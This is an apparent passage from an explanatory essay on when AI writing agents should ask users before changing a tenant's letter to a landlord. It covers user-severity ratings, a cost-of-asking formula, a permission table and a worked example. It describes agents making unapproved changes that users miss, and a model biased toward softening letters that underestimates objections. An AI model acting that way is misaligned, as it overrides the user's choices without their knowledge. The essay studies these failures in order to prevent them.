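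The researchers then showed descriptions of such failures to 73 experienced users. Those who rated needless questions gave them an average severity of about 1.9 out of 5, significantly below the other failures. Raters considered acting without asking both serious and hard to notice. Across all 23 types of failure, people expected the more serious ones to be harder to spot. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they estimated how noticeable a failure would be without being tested on it. But if their estimates are right, complaints are a poor guide for providers, because users will report needless questions but miss many of the changes made without asking.

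A simple calculation helps to decide when to interrupt. Pochampally and colleagues cite Eric Horvitz's principle that an automated agent should weigh the expected cost of acting against that of deferring to the user. Let *p* be the chance that the tenant would object to a change, *L* the loss if the agent makes it anyway, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose answering a question takes attention that the tenant values at ten cents. If moving a comma has a 1 per cent chance of an objection and the loss would be $1, the expected loss (p × L) is one cent, so the agent shouldn't ask. Suppose removing the threat about the rent has a 40 per cent chance of an objection, and the loss would be $300 because the landlord leaves the flat cold for another fortnight. The expected loss is then $120, so the agent should ask.

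The calculation's weak point is *p*, which the model has to estimate. A model that tends to soften letters will probably overestimate how many people want softer letters, and so give a low *p* to the changes it is most prone to make. The calculation is useful for trivial edits, but the model should not use it to justify staying silent when it removes something the tenant chose to say.

Asking a person to approve every change can make a letter less faithful, because attention runs out, as Meta's executives argued when they launched Muse. Suppose a tenant's letter has 40 changes, and the three that matter are all wrong. If the tenant sees only those three and notices each error 90 per cent of the time, they will catch 2.7 on average. If they see all 40 and their attention drops so far that they notice only a quarter of the errors, they will catch 0.75 on average.

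Detailed settings have a similar drawback. Pochampally and colleagues suggest permissions like those on a phone, such as always asking before sending an e-mail and never before searching files. But they warn that people given too many options may choose settings that are far too loose or too strict. Mittal and colleagues found that participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing an agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to rewrite their instructions or check the work themselves. It seems more likely that people will keep using a short schedule with one review at the end than a long list of settings.

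### A permission schedule for the tenant's letter

For the boiler letter, the schedule could look like this. It would apply by default, before the tenant had chosen anything.

| The agent may do this freely | It must show this first | It may never do this |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, grammar and layout | Make the letter noticeably calmer or angrier | Invent a fact, such as the doctor |
| Remove words that only repeat others | Leave out something the tenant chose to say, such as the cat or the threat | Say that the tenant has kept to every term of the lease |
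| Replace slang with plain words of the same force | Add a reason or a fact, such as the risk of frozen pipes | Offer or accept a deal that the tenant has not decided on |
| Prepare several drafts | Send the letter | Change the text after the tenant has approved it |

The other dimensions take only a few lines to state. The agent may read the lease and the texts to the landlord, but not the tenant's medical records or bank statements. It may write only to the landlord. The permission ends when the boiler works or after thirty days, whichever comes first, and the tenant can withdraw it at any time. Software can enforce most of these limits, as South and colleagues describe, by giving the agent access only to the lease and those texts and letting it send messages only to the landlord's address.

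The tenant can loosen the rules in the middle column, but only by saying so. For example, someone who writes to landlords for a living might let the agent adjust the tone without asking. The tenant can't loosen the rules in the right-hand column, because they protect the landlord, the tenant's right to decide and the meaning of approval.

Under this schedule, the agent reads the lease and prepares a draft:

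> The boiler has been broken for nine days, and you have not answered three texts. It's freezing in here. Get the boiler fixed by Friday, or I will not pay next month's rent.

The agent shows the original beside its draft and lists three points. The draft leaves out the cat because the lease forbids pets. It keeps the threat to withhold rent, though doing so could lead to an eviction case, depending on local law. It also sounds calmer than the tenant did, because it drops "can't be bothered" and "I'm done being polite". The tenant agrees to leave out the cat, keeps the threat, puts "I'm done being polite" back and presses "send". This takes perhaps half a minute, and the tenant has chosen to include both the risk and the rudeness.

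If the tenant has fallen asleep before answering, the AI representative waits to send the letter. The delay is only a few hours, whereas a letter that mentions the cat would do damage that no later message could repair. A tenant who can't wait could say beforehand which version to send at nine the next morning.

Suppose the landlord then replies that an engineer can come on Thursday at two, and asks whether the tenant has any pets, since the engineer has a bad allergy. The agent may acknowledge the message and say that the tenant will answer. It must not confirm Thursday unless the tenant has said that day suits them. It must pass on the question about pets at once, because the answer could now affect the engineer's health. If the tenant tells it to reply that there are none, it should refuse and tell the tenant so.
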